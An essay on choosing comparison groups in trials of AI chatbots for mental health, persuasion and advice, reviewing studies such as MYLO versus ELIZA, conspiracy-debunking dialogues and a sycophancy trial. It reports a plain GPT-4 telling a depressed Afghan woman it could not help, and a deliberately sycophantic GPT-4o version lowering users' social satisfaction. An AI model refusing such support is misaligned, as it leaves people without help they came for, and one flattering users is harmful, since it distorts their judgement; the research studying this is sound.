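Researchers who withhold their own chatbot from a comparison group can't easily stop its members from using ChatGPT. Birk and colleagues think more people may already use chatbots than therapists for mental health support. They also cite phone data from over 6,000 young Americans, whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, though a small group used them for more than 40 minutes a day. An untreated group will therefore probably include many people who hardly use AI and a few who use it heavily.

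When people in the untreated arm use another chatbot, the assistant looks less effective than it would compared with no chatbot. Suppose that 30% of the untreated arm in the invented trial found another chatbot that helped them as much as the assistant would have. The assistant's measured advantage would shrink from 3.4 points to about 2.4. Any measured harm would shrink in the same way. The smaller figure is still a fair estimate of what the assistant adds to people's existing habits. To know which comparison they have made, researchers should ask all participants about their other AI use, or record it, throughout the trial.

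### What the pooled trials say

Most trials of mental health apps compare them only with passive groups, such as waiting lists. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* classified 110 studies by type of comparison group and found that 58% used only passive groups and 35% used only active ones, which in this review include usual care.

The average effects against this mix of comparison groups are small. Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2024), in *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps*, pooled 176 trials of apps of all kinds and found an advantage of 0.28 for depression and 0.26 for anxiety. Sohn and colleagues pooled 39 chatbot trials and found an advantage of 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety.

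The reviews differ on how much these figures depend on the comparison group. The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety*, a summary of the 176-trial analysis, reports larger effects against inactive groups than against placebo apps or usual care. It describes this as evidence of a "digital placebo effect", a benefit from using any app. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if people put off self-help while they waited.

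Sohn and colleagues found that the effects of chatbots did not differ significantly between trials that used untreated groups, groups that received information or attention, and groups that received another active treatment. *Effectiveness of Digital Lifestyle Interventions on Depression, Anxiety, Stress, and Well-Being* also found similar effects across types of comparison group. These results suggest that the choice of comparison group does not have a very large influence on the measured effect. They don't rule out a moderate influence, at least for chatbots, because results varied widely across the 39 chatbot trials and dividing them into three sets leaves few in each.

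Comparing different trials is a weak method because researchers who choose an active comparator may also recruit sicker people or run longer studies. A trial avoids this problem if it randomises people among the chatbot, an active comparator and no treatment, as Kuta and colleagues did with their questionnaire-only arm.

Sohn and colleagues found larger effects on depression in people with a diagnosed illness or serious symptoms (0.64) than in people with milder symptoms (0.34) or no particular symptoms (0.07). These figures are differences between randomised arms, so regression to the mean should cancel out, although they warn that it may explain part of the pattern. A better reason for caution is that people in greater distress may respond more to attention and hope. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, often because people rated their own symptoms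 and knew which group they were in.

*Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 30 trials whose comparison groups used a digital placebo, a program that resembles the treatment but with its active part removed or weakened. Depression in these groups fell by 0.44 standard deviations from before to after, a change that includes regression to the mean and recovery as well as any placebo effect. The drop was larger in people with psychiatric disorders and in people with higher initial scores, which is what regression would produce.

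The small difference between the 0.44 for placebo apps and the 0.37 for waiting lists in the psychotherapy trials is not good evidence that a placebo app adds almost nothing, because the two groups of people are too different. Everyone in the psychotherapy trials was depressed, while more than half of the placebo-app trials enrolled people who were not patients. Hosono and colleagues recommend using their figures to plan the size of future trials, which is a more suitable use.

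Untreated groups can also mislead researchers about which parts of an app work. Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying what works in mental health apps*, listed the therapeutic techniques, such as relaxation or problem-solving, that each group received in 169 trials. The app groups averaged 6.8 techniques and the comparison groups averaged 0.7. Most of the techniques were associated with greater improvement in depression, as was receiving more of them. But the analysis included the comparison groups, most of which were on a waiting list or received usual care or no treatment. A relaxation exercise could therefore appear effective because the people who received it had an app and most of those who didn't receive it had no app.

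### Giving the comparison group something to do

A matched activity can control for more of the nonspecific effects than an untreated group can. Which ones it controls for depends on how closely it resembles using the chatbot.

| Comparison group's activity | What it can equalise | What stays in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Guided writing or a questionnaire | Time, topic and reflection | Getting replies, and feeling answerable to someone |
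| Word games | Time, daily routine and reminders | Reflection, talking about oneself and company |
| Popular videos and articles | Time, advice and a sense of being helped | Personal replies and putting one's problem into words |
| Web search | Looking for information | The AI's choice and wording of facts, and the ease of asking |
| Reading a fixed text | The arguments and facts | Being able to object and get an answer |

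People's expectations can still differ in every row, because they know what they are using.

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, compared a chatbot with both an untreated group and a closely matched activity. They asked employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals for the next month. One group only typed in their goals. Another spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their background, their priorities and the work that energised them. The third discussed the same subjects for about 22 minutes with Leon, a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress. The analysis covers 323 of the 517 people who started.

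| Comparison | Progress on goals (d) | Feeling accountable (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Leon v. no support | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Questionnaire v. no support | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Leon v. questionnaire | 0.08 | 0.43 |

On the seven-point progress scale, people who talked to Leon scored 0.43 points higher than people without support, and people who answered the questionnaire scored 0.32 points higher. Taken at face value, these differences mean that about three-quarters of Leon's benefit came from spending 20 minutes thinking about one's goals. That fraction is uncertain because the questionnaire's advantage over no support was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076). The results are also consistent with anything from Leon doing slightly worse than the questionnaire to Leon doing about 0.35 points better.

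Schimpf and colleagues argue that, compared with written reflection, Leon adds accountability, the feeling that one will have to explain oneself later. People did feel more accountable after talking to Leon. The evidence that this feeling led to more progress is weaker. The researchers did not randomise the feeling, and people who felt accountable also tended to say they would recommend the service, so both answers may partly reflect general enthusiasm. The effect through accountability was also not statistically significant when they compared Leon with no support, although the difference in accountability was larger in that comparison.

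Leon also invited people to check in again later. Researchers could end the questionnaire with a note that someone will ask about progress in two weeks. If that raised accountability as much as Leon did, the benefit would come from the promised check-in rather than from conversation.

A writing task can also be a treatment. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* (2025) reports on a trial by Laura Vowels and colleagues with 258 people who were in conflict with a partner. Half discussed the conflict with Amanda, a chatbot based on GPT-4o, in at least 20 exchanges. The others did an evidence-based exercise in which they wrote about the conflict from the viewpoint of a neutral person who wants the best for everyone. Both groups reported improvements in the problem, the relationship and their well-being, immediately afterwards and two weeks later, with no significant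 difference between the groups.

The press release concludes that a session with Amanda can be as beneficial as the writing task. A trial of this size could easily miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so "no clear difference" would be more accurate. Vowels also says that a session can meaningfully improve relationship satisfaction, but the trial had no untreated arm. The researchers recruited people in the middle of a disagreement, and many disagreements cool within two weeks, so satisfaction might have improved without either exercise. The similar results could mean that both exercises helped, mainly by prompting reflection, or that neither did.

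The comparison activity needs to match the chatbot conversation in length as well as topic. In Heffner and colleagues' study, chatting took much longer than journaling. Schimpf and colleagues kept their two activities about equally long by setting a 20-minute minimum, but people who run out of things to write before the time is up may become bored or annoyed.

### Word games and human strangers

Word games are a better comparison than writing about one's problems for testing whether conversation itself helps, because such writing includes much of what people do in a conversation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared Replika with word games. All 183 participants had to spend at least ten minutes a day on their task and complete four surveys and two recorded interviews, so both groups had the same routine and much the same attention from the researchers.

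After 21 days, Replika had made no significant overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. This is evidence against a large benefit and against serious damage to people's friendships over that period. Small effects in either direction remain possible. In the invented trial, the assistant's users improved by 2.4 points more than the word-game players (d = 0.24). A simple comparison of 183 people would miss an effect of that size more than half the time.

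People who saw Replika as more humanlike said that it affected their relationships more. That comparison is among Replika's users, who chose how to think of it, so having a comparison group that played word games doesn't show whether seeing Replika as humanlike caused any change.

Participants in the comparison group can talk with a human stranger instead of a chatbot. This tests whether people get more from an AI than from another person. Shi and colleagues compared AI and human support this way in 2026. The difference between the groups includes the effect of the AI label, unless researchers hide the partner's identity and participants can't guess it from the speed or style of the replies.

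### Content that people already find online

Someone who feels low and has no therapist is more likely to watch a video than to do nothing. Kaveladze and colleagues used online content of this kind as a comparison in a trial with 916 people who had raised levels of depression or anxiety. The trial did not test a chatbot. One group completed a short program based on behavioural activation, a therapy that encourages people to do rewarding things. Another group searched the web for content that might help them. The third browsed a library of 120 popular items, including videos, articles and podcasts. Students and members of online support groups had recommended half of the items.

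Eight weeks later, distress had fallen by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 27 (d = 0.40), and no two arms differed by more than d = 0.15. The program built by psychologists did about as well as other people's favourite videos. Like the same team's loneliness trial, this one had no untreated arm, so regression to the mean could account for much of the fall.

The arms differed more in their dropout rates. During the session, 26% of those searching the web on their own dropped out, compared with 10% of those using the library and 5% of those using the program. Participants also considered web searching less credible than either alternative. A chatbot tested against unguided searching would therefore have an advantage, since people expect less from searching and are more likely to give up on it. Comparing it with the library is a fairer test of whether a chatbot's content is better than what people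 can already find.

Birk and colleagues describe these libraries as nearly indistinguishable from purpose-built programs in credibility, expectancy and outcomes, which is accurate for the trial on depression and anxiety. In the loneliness trial, however, people found the library less credible than the purpose-built exercise (d = 0.32), so researchers should check expectations again whenever they adapt a library to a new problem.

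### Search engines and fixed texts

For studies of knowledge, the natural alternative to a chatbot is a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in total, some of whom discussed political issues with an AI while others looked them up online. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell to the same extent in both groups, across different issues, models and instructions to the models.

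This comparison suits the worry that prompted the study, that chatbots would misinform voters. Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed the British public and found that 13% of eligible voters had used conversational AI for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. If those people would otherwise have searched the web, a chatbot harms them only if it leaves them worse informed than searching would.

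People who use a chatbot and people who use a search engine can show equal gains even if they learned in different ways. A chatbot might give people better facts but make them less likely to check those facts, and the two effects could cancel out. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their links, so researchers should record what people in a search group read.

Studies of persuasion need a different comparison for each claim. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes three experiments in which over 76,000 people talked to one of 19 models about political issues. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This comparison removes regression to the mean and the effect of being asked the same question twice, but it can't separate the effects of the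 facts, the wording and the back-and-forth.

AISI varied the models' instructions to find out what made them persuasive. Telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring the message to the individual changed opinions by less than one percentage point. These comparisons suggest that much of the effect comes from information, which people could also get by reading.

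Researchers can test that possibility with a fixed text, but it has to contain as much information as the conversation. Suppose a conversation moves opinion by 9 points and a 200-word message on the same issue moves it by 6. The extra 3 points might come from dialogue or from the additional facts the model had room to mention. If a longer text with every fact from the conversation moved opinion by 8 points, dialogue would account for only 1 of the 3. A transcript of someone else's conversation would match both the facts and the wording, though readers might skim objections they would never have raised themselves.

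Giving the comparison group a fixed text can be a problem in mental health studies because reading it may itself be a treatment. *The ANU WellBeing study*, a plan for a trial of online help for depression, avoided ordinary mental health websites as a comparison because there is evidence that their information can improve mental health. Existing sites about general well-being were also unsuitable because many included advice that might be effective, such as exercise programs, and their owners could change them during the trial, so the researchers built their own website.

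## Sham chat: conversation without the ingredient under test

People who read a website or write in a journal know they have no chatbot. A sham chat gives the comparison group a chatbot too. In the invented loneliness trial, the assistant beat the sham chat by 1 point.

### How researchers build one

A good sham chat has the same interface as the tested chatbot, replies as quickly and politely, writes about as much and lasts as long. Researchers have to remove the ingredient under test without making the chat worse in other ways.

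The easiest way to create a sham chat is to keep the model and change the subject, so that one group discusses its problems and the other discusses hobbies. The impersonal topics in Fang and colleagues' trial of ChatGPT worked in much the same way. The groups then differ in everything that comes with discussing a problem, such as dwelling on it, putting it into words and getting advice.

Some researchers use an older program as the sham and keep the topic the same. Older programs tend to be worse at almost everything, so the tested chatbot may get better results because it writes better, not because of its therapeutic method. With a modern language model, researchers can keep both the model and the topic the same and change only the instructions, for example by telling it to listen without giving advice. This isolates the ingredient best, as long as the model follows the instructions.

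Developers of medical software have more experience with shams. *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of programs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Of 313 studies with a comparison group, 68 used a sham. In 48 of these, the researchers replaced the active part with a neutral one, for example by showing neutral pictures instead of positive ones. In six, they removed the active part. One of these apps showed a timer where the real version offered coping strategies. Seven shams were weaker versions of the treatment, such as a training game that stayed easy, and seven contained an active ingredient meant for a different problem.

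### Personal advice compared with a chat about hobbies

The UK AI Security Institute compared personal advice from AI with AI conversation about another subject. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, each talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Participants first filled in well-being questionnaires, chose health, careers or relationships, and answered 16 questions about that area. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine arms.

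In eight arms, GPT-4o discussed the area the person had chosen. These arms covered every combination of three settings: whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete advice, and whether the model was given the person's background and questionnaire answers. In the ninth arm, people talked about a hobby or interest, and GPT-4o's only special instruction was to stay on that subject. As an extra safety filter, a separate program screened every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful.

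About 95% of participants answered again two to three weeks later, with no sign that dropout differed between arms. The table compares the eight advice arms with the hobby arm. Well-being is a combined score from ten questionnaires.

| Outcome | Advice minus hobby chat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 16 percentage points | 10 to 22 |
| Change in well-being straight after the chat | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
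| Change in well-being after two to three weeks | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

In the advice arms, 75.6% of participants said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby arm. GPT-4o gave advice in this sham condition too, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The 16-point gap is therefore between frequent advice about personal problems and less frequent advice about hobbies, which is usually easier to follow because trying a new board game takes less resolve than confronting a manager. These figures are also self-reported, and some participants in either arm may have said yes to seem cooperative.

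Luettgau and colleagues found that people felt worse after personal advice than after a hobby chat, but their trial had no untreated arm to support their conclusion that advice "temporarily reduced well-being". They also say that the hobby chat gave people a temporary lift. All participants had just answered 16 questions about their health, work or relationships. The conversation that followed may have been a welcome distraction for the hobby group, while the others went on thinking about their problem.

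By the follow-up, well-being had returned to roughly its starting level in both groups. The researchers had not selected people for distress, so regression to the mean should have moved the average very little. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that one session brings no lasting benefit to the average person, though we can't infer much from it about people who ask a chatbot for advice every day.

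The comparison with the hobby chat was most useful for detecting harm. Luettgau and colleagues counted people who moved above the clinical threshold on a two-question screen for depression or anxiety, and those whose score on either screen rose by at least two points. On each measure, about 6% to 8% of participants got worse, and the rate was much the same after advice from GPT-4o as after a chat about hobbies. Without a comparison group, researchers could have reported that one person in 14 deteriorated clinically after taking GPT-4o's advice.

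Regression to the mean and chance probably explain some of these cases, since a small change in two answers can cross the threshold on such short questionnaires. But the trial doesn't rule out a modest harm, because the hobby arm had only about 240 people at follow-up, which gives a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points. It also can't show whether talking to GPT-4o makes some people worse regardless of topic, since people in every arm talked to it.

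In the advice arms, people who followed the advice had gained 0.11 more well-being by the follow-up than people who didn't. The same gap was 0.17 in the hobby arm, so the advice itself may not be the cause. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who report following advice may also be inclined to report feeling better, perhaps because they think the study expects it. Motivated people may also be more likely both to act on suggestions and to improve.

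Giving GPT-4o access to personal information raised the share of participants who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and slightly raised well-being at follow-up. But even personalised advice left people no better off than a chat about hobbies. A study that compared only GPT-4o with and without personal information might have presented personalisation as a way to improve users' lives.

### MYLO and ELIZA

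Researchers were comparing chatbots with older programs well before ChatGPT. They usually chose ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, which imitates a therapist by mostly turning people's statements into questions. If someone says their boyfriend made them come here, ELIZA asks whether he did. The chatbot Manage Your Life Online (MYLO) asks questions based on a therapy called the method of levels, which encourages people to notice their thoughts as they talk and to see the problem differently.

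*Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)*, the pilot trial by Gaffney, Mansell and colleagues (2014), randomly assigned 48 students with a current problem to one of the two programs. Distress fell in both groups. Students found MYLO more helpful and felt that it did more to resolve their problem. Those who had expected more from computer-based help also rated MYLO as more helpful, so some of its advantage may have depended on their prior expectations.

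In *Manage Your Life Online* (2018), Bird, Mansell and colleagues repeated the comparison over the internet with students and staff at two English universities. They advertised for people with a problem that was currently causing distress. Participants described the problem, rated their distress from 0 to 10, used one of the programs for as long as they liked and then rated their distress again.

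| | MYLO (85 people) | ELIZA (86 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress before | 6.42 | 6.34 |
| Distress straight after | 5.12 | 5.47 |
| Average time with the program | 13 minutes | 5 minutes |

The programs differed by 0.43 points in how far distress fell (a d of about 0.2), which was not statistically significant. A simple comparison would need about 330 people to reliably detect the difference of 0.31 found in the pilot, so the trial was too small to show that the programs were equally good.

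Bird and colleagues acknowledge that people might have recovered without either program. They think regression to the mean is less likely to explain the immediate fall, because people used the programs for only about ten minutes on average. That is reasonable, but people gave their first rating just after describing something that upset them, as in Shimgekar and colleagues' study, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

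Distress fell further over the next two weeks, but only 67 of the 171 people returned. Another 42 completed the first questionnaire and then dropped out, and the researchers could not tell which program, if any, they had received. The results therefore leave out anyone who gave up on MYLO or ELIZA partway through a session.

Bennion, Hardy, Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Usability, acceptability and effectiveness of web-based conversational agents to facilitate problem solving*, tested the programs on 112 older adults. MYLO's users were less distressed at follow-up, though this result came from post hoc tests. The groups did not differ in how far they had resolved their problems. As in 2018, people spent longer with MYLO, so a small advantage for MYLO could come from its questions or from the extra time spent on the problem.

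### Unrelated chats in studies of persuasion

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence. The comparison group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% after the debunking conversation, and the effect was still there two months later.

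The paper later needed correcting. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers told *Science* they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 748 people in one experiment and 1,346 in the other, which still show an estimated reduction of about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

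Screening matters here because it selects people with high scores. In two newer experiments, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026, *Just the Facts*) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100, then kept only those who rated it at least 50. The average rating in the second experiment was 80.7, so we might expect a good deal of regression to the mean.

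To measure regression to the mean, the researchers assigned 203 people to a conversation about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Using three topics made the result less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Belief fell by 1.4 points in this group and by 14.6 points after a debunking conversation, so regression to the mean was a small part of the drop after debunking.

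The small fall makes sense because the threshold excluded only about 11% of the people who had named a real conspiracy theory, a much milder selection than the average of 80.7 suggests. With a test-retest correlation of 0.7, the formula for regression to the mean gives a fall of roughly 1 point. The two ratings were also close together in time, which limits regression. A study that follows people for two months therefore needs to follow the comparison group for just as long.

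An unrelated chat gives the control group the experience of talking to an AI, but not of having one disagree with them. Someone who has just spent several minutes hearing why a theory is wrong can guess which answer the researchers hope for. Costello and colleagues tested this indirectly in their first experiment by warning some participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning and by 10.9 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. If people were mainly being polite, telling them the goal should have made the fall larger. However, many people in the unwarned group had probably worked out the goal already.

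The same experiment included a stricter sham. The AI still discussed the theory and called it false, but it was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Belief fell by 3.8 points, so about two-thirds of the 10.9-point fall depended on the facts and arguments. The other third includes regression to the mean, politeness and the effect of hearing an AI disagree. It may also include some persuasion by rapport or storytelling, which the instructions still allowed.

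The unrelated chat is the right comparison for the claim that a conversation with an AI can reduce belief in a conspiracy theory. The stricter sham is better for the claim that evidence is what changes people's minds. Conversation itself seems to add little, since a single message tailored to the person's belief achieved about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue in the second experiment.

In a trial published by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, 1,224 believers in antisemitic conspiracy theories received either a debunking dialogue, a chat about working from home, or a bare statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. By including the bare statement, researchers can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being contradicted.

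People might also change their minds because they trust an AI to be neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which also compared "AI" and "human" labels with a control group, concludes that the chatbots work despite people knowing they are AI.

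### How a sham goes wrong

A sham that helps people too much can hide a real effect. In one trial that Bos and colleagues reviewed, anxious adolescents played either a game that taught them to manage their emotions or an ordinary commercial video game. Both groups improved by similar amounts. The researchers suggested that the commercial game might have trained some of the same skills, since it also rewards players for working towards a goal despite frustration.

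A sham can also include the ingredient under test, as the hobby chat did when it gave advice. In a trial of an app for problem drinkers, the sham offered brief information and advice about drinking. People spent 31 minutes on it, compared with 20 on the real app, and both groups improved. Language models are especially likely to add the ingredient because their developers train them to be helpful. A model told only to listen may still suggest seeing a doctor or taking a walk. Researchers can check for this by counting the suggestions in both arms, as Luettgau and colleagues did.

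But researchers can also make excuses for a treatment that does no better than the sham by saying that the sham contained some of the active ingredient or helped in other ways. Bos and colleagues found ten trials in which the treatment and the sham brought similar improvement. Only a few of the research teams concluded that their treatment might not work, and most looked for faults in the sham. Blaming the sham is more convincing if researchers state before the trial which parts of the program they consider active and how much of each the sham contains.

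A poor sham makes the tested chatbot look better than it is. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of GPT-4 in a pilot trial with Afghan women, one instructed to be a supportive listener and one with no special instructions. When a user said she was depressed, the version without instructions replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and told her to talk to a professional or someone she trusted. For a woman in Afghanistan, where mental health workers are scarce and asking for help carries a stigma, that could be worse than no reply.

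People also tend to spend less time with a dull sham. Users spent 5 minutes on average with ELIZA and 13 with MYLO. Adjusting for time could bias the results, as in Fang and colleagues' comparison of voice with text. A fixed session length, like the 20 minutes in the advice trial, works better. But if researchers claim that a chatbot helps by keeping people engaged, the extra time is part of its effect and they shouldn't remove it.

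Few published trials report enough information to judge this. Of the 43 sham-controlled trials with results in Bos and colleagues' review, only 11 reported how engaged or satisfied participants were in both arms. The review covers software for medical conditions in general and only includes research up to 2021, before ChatGPT, so current chatbot trials may report this more or less often.

### Testing the sham before the trial

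None of the 68 studies with a sham in the review had validated it beforehand, although a few cited earlier research in which the same program had shown no benefit. *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* (Gallegos, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked for a sham for a planned trial of KIOS, an app that supports people taking medication for opioid addiction.

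The sham copied the look of KIOS, including its colours, buttons, login page and emergency contacts. It replaced personalised support with true-or-false questions about drugs, based on government educational material. Its reminders contained only a notice that the user had set them, whereas a KIOS reminder might include an instruction to take a slow, deep breath.

Twenty-one people used the sham for four weeks. Gallegos and colleagues had decided in advance that it would pass if people believed it was a real treatment and their depression and quality of life did not improve. In interviews, 19 of 20 people said they had believed it was real. Average depression scores went from 10.7 to 11.8, but neither this change nor the change in quality of life was significant. The researchers concluded that the sham was suitable.

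The test was a good idea, but the evidence is weak. The study had no comparison group, so a helpful app could have produced the same scores if users would otherwise have become more depressed that month. With 21 people, the study would usually miss an improvement smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations of the individual changes.

The result on belief also may not hold in a real trial, where people know that they might receive a sham. These participants knew only that they were testing an app with information about substance use, so they had little reason to suspect one. Most of them liked the app but said that it would not change their drug use. They believed it was genuine without expecting much from it, so people given KIOS might well have higher hopes.

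A deeper problem with requiring a sham to bring no improvement is that a sham is supposed to reproduce the benefits of attention, routine and hope, so that researchers can subtract them. In the invented trial, the sham chat lowers loneliness by 2.4 points more than no treatment does, and it would be a worse sham if it didn't. Bos and colleagues use the better standard that a sham should match the treatment in its nonspecific effects and in how much it engages people.

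Researchers could test a sham chat against that standard in a small randomised pilot. They would compare participants' expectations and guesses, and check whether people wrote as much to the sham as to the real chatbot and came back to it as often.

### When the sham does as well as the real chatbot

If loneliness falls equally with the assistant and the sham chat, researchers can't tell from that comparison alone whether both helped or neither did. The same problem arose when the couples' chatbot Amanda was compared with a writing task, and when Bird and colleagues compared MYLO with ELIZA. Bird and colleagues recommended adding a group with no treatment.

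Two trials in Bos and colleagues' review show why a third arm is useful. Teng and colleagues tested a phone app meant to reduce anxiety by training people's attention. Users saw a threatening word and a neutral word, and then a letter that replaced one of them. In the real training the letter always replaced the neutral word, to draw attention away from the threat, while in the sham it replaced either word at random. Anxiety fell by similar amounts in both groups, and both did better than people on a waiting list. The letter's position did not explain this advantage over waiting. Something else about using the app seems to have helped, or else waiting held people back.

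Davies and colleagues tested online information about the risks of heavy drinking. Their sham asked people to imagine seeing such information, and another group received nothing. People improved about as much with the sham as with the real information, and the results for the sham and for no treatment were very similar, so the improvement seems to have needed no program at all. The researchers thought that answering questions about drinking, or a heavier workload late in the term, might have made people drink less.

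A third arm can also show which of two chatbot groups' scores changed. In Sahab and colleagues' trial, each arm had 20 women, who either chatted for an hour or went on a waiting list. The researchers measured anxiety and depression together on a scale from 0 to 42, before the chat and a week after it.

| Arm | Before | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a supportive listener | 19.65 | 17.05 | −2.60 |
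| GPT-4 without special instructions | 17.35 | 20.50 | +3.15 |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 | +1.65 |

The supportive listener had an advantage of 1.10 standard deviations over plain GPT-4 and 0.74 over the waiting list. A trial with only the two chatbots would have given the larger figure, and readers might have assumed that all of it was benefit from the supportive instructions.

These results don't show that plain GPT-4 made the women worse. Their scores rose significantly and the waiting list's did not, but the two rises differed by 1.5 points, less than the standard error of that difference (about 1.7). The women with plain GPT-4 also happened to start with the lowest scores and those with the supportive listener with the highest, so regression to the mean would raise the first group's scores and lower the second's, as happened. With 20 people in each arm, all these figures are very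 uncertain.

Bos and colleagues give a rule for interpreting a trial in which treatment and sham do equally well. If the sham differed from the treatment only in the active part, and people did not engage with it more, the active part probably doesn't work. By this rule, the 2018 trial counts against MYLO's method, because ELIZA did about as well in less than half the time. But ELIZA differed from MYLO in many ways, and the rule doesn't account for chance. Showing that two chatbots are equivalent requires a separate test and usually many more people.

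Researchers in the invented trial would need nearly 1,600 people in each of the two arms to have an 80% chance of detecting the assistant's 1-point advantage over the sham chat. They would need only about 140 in each arm to have the same chance of detecting the assistant's 3.4-point advantage over no treatment. A trial large enough to compare an assistant with a good sham could therefore add a useful untreated arm by increasing its sample by less than a tenth.

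## Comparing one assistant with another

Researchers can also give both arms a capable assistant and the same topics to discuss, and change a single behaviour, such as how readily the assistant agrees with its user. Both arms then get the same attention, routine and conversation. They also start with similar expectations if everyone reads the same description. If their outcomes differ, the behaviour is the likely cause. But as with a sham chat, this comparison alone can't show whether either assistant helped or harmed people.

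### Sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm whatever its user thinks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied its effects using versions of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version questioned the user's views.

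The researchers made the sycophantic version with an instruction alone. Language models tend to affirm people anyway, so for the neutral version they used a second call to the model to remove validating language from each reply. The challenging version used the neutral instructions plus a hidden exchange at the start, in which a user asked the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

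In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. Those who used the sycophantic version felt they got more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but about as much practical information (d = 0.07). This suggests that the neutral version was not simply a worse adviser. In another experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18).

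The three-week trial randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of the three versions or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Sycophancy probably has a larger effect in such conversations than in everyday use.

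People with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral version (5.51 vs. 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. In the sycophantic group, willingness to ask the chatbot for advice was also closer to willingness to ask friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

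Willingness to seek advice was one of four primary outcomes. The sycophantic and neutral versions did not differ significantly on the other three, which were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and inflated self-regard. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though the researchers had registered it in advance and the difference remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. I would want to see the satisfaction result repeated before relying on it.

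The neutral version helps to show where a difference comes from. People with the sycophantic version felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging version, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. The likelier explanation is that criticism makes people less sure, but without the neutral version the researchers could have concluded that flattery makes them surer.

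Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic version lowered satisfaction because it made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. They measured how much more understood participants felt by other people than by their chatbot. This gap was 0.56 points with the neutral version and 0.13 with the sycophantic one, and it statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

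This is weak evidence for their explanation because the gap combines two ratings. The sycophantic version mainly raised participants' rating of the chatbot. Their rating of the people around them hardly differed between versions (d = −0.08), but it probably correlates with satisfaction whichever version they use. The difference between the ratings can therefore correlate with both the chatbot version and satisfaction, even if neither rating links the two. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not account for the difference in satisfaction by itself.

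### Which version moved people

The difference between two versions is also the difference between their effects:

sycophantic − neutral = (sycophantic − no AI) − (neutral − no AI)

The same 0.19-point difference in satisfaction can therefore have several causes, depending on how satisfied people would have been without a chatbot:

| Average satisfaction without AI | Effect of sycophantic version | Effect of neutral version |
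|---|---|---|
| 5.70 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 5.60 | −0.09 | +0.10 |
| 5.51 | 0 | +0.19 |

The bottom row is plausible. Hearing several perspectives on a quarrel might help people get on better with their friends, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic version gave more self-focused advice than the other versions did.

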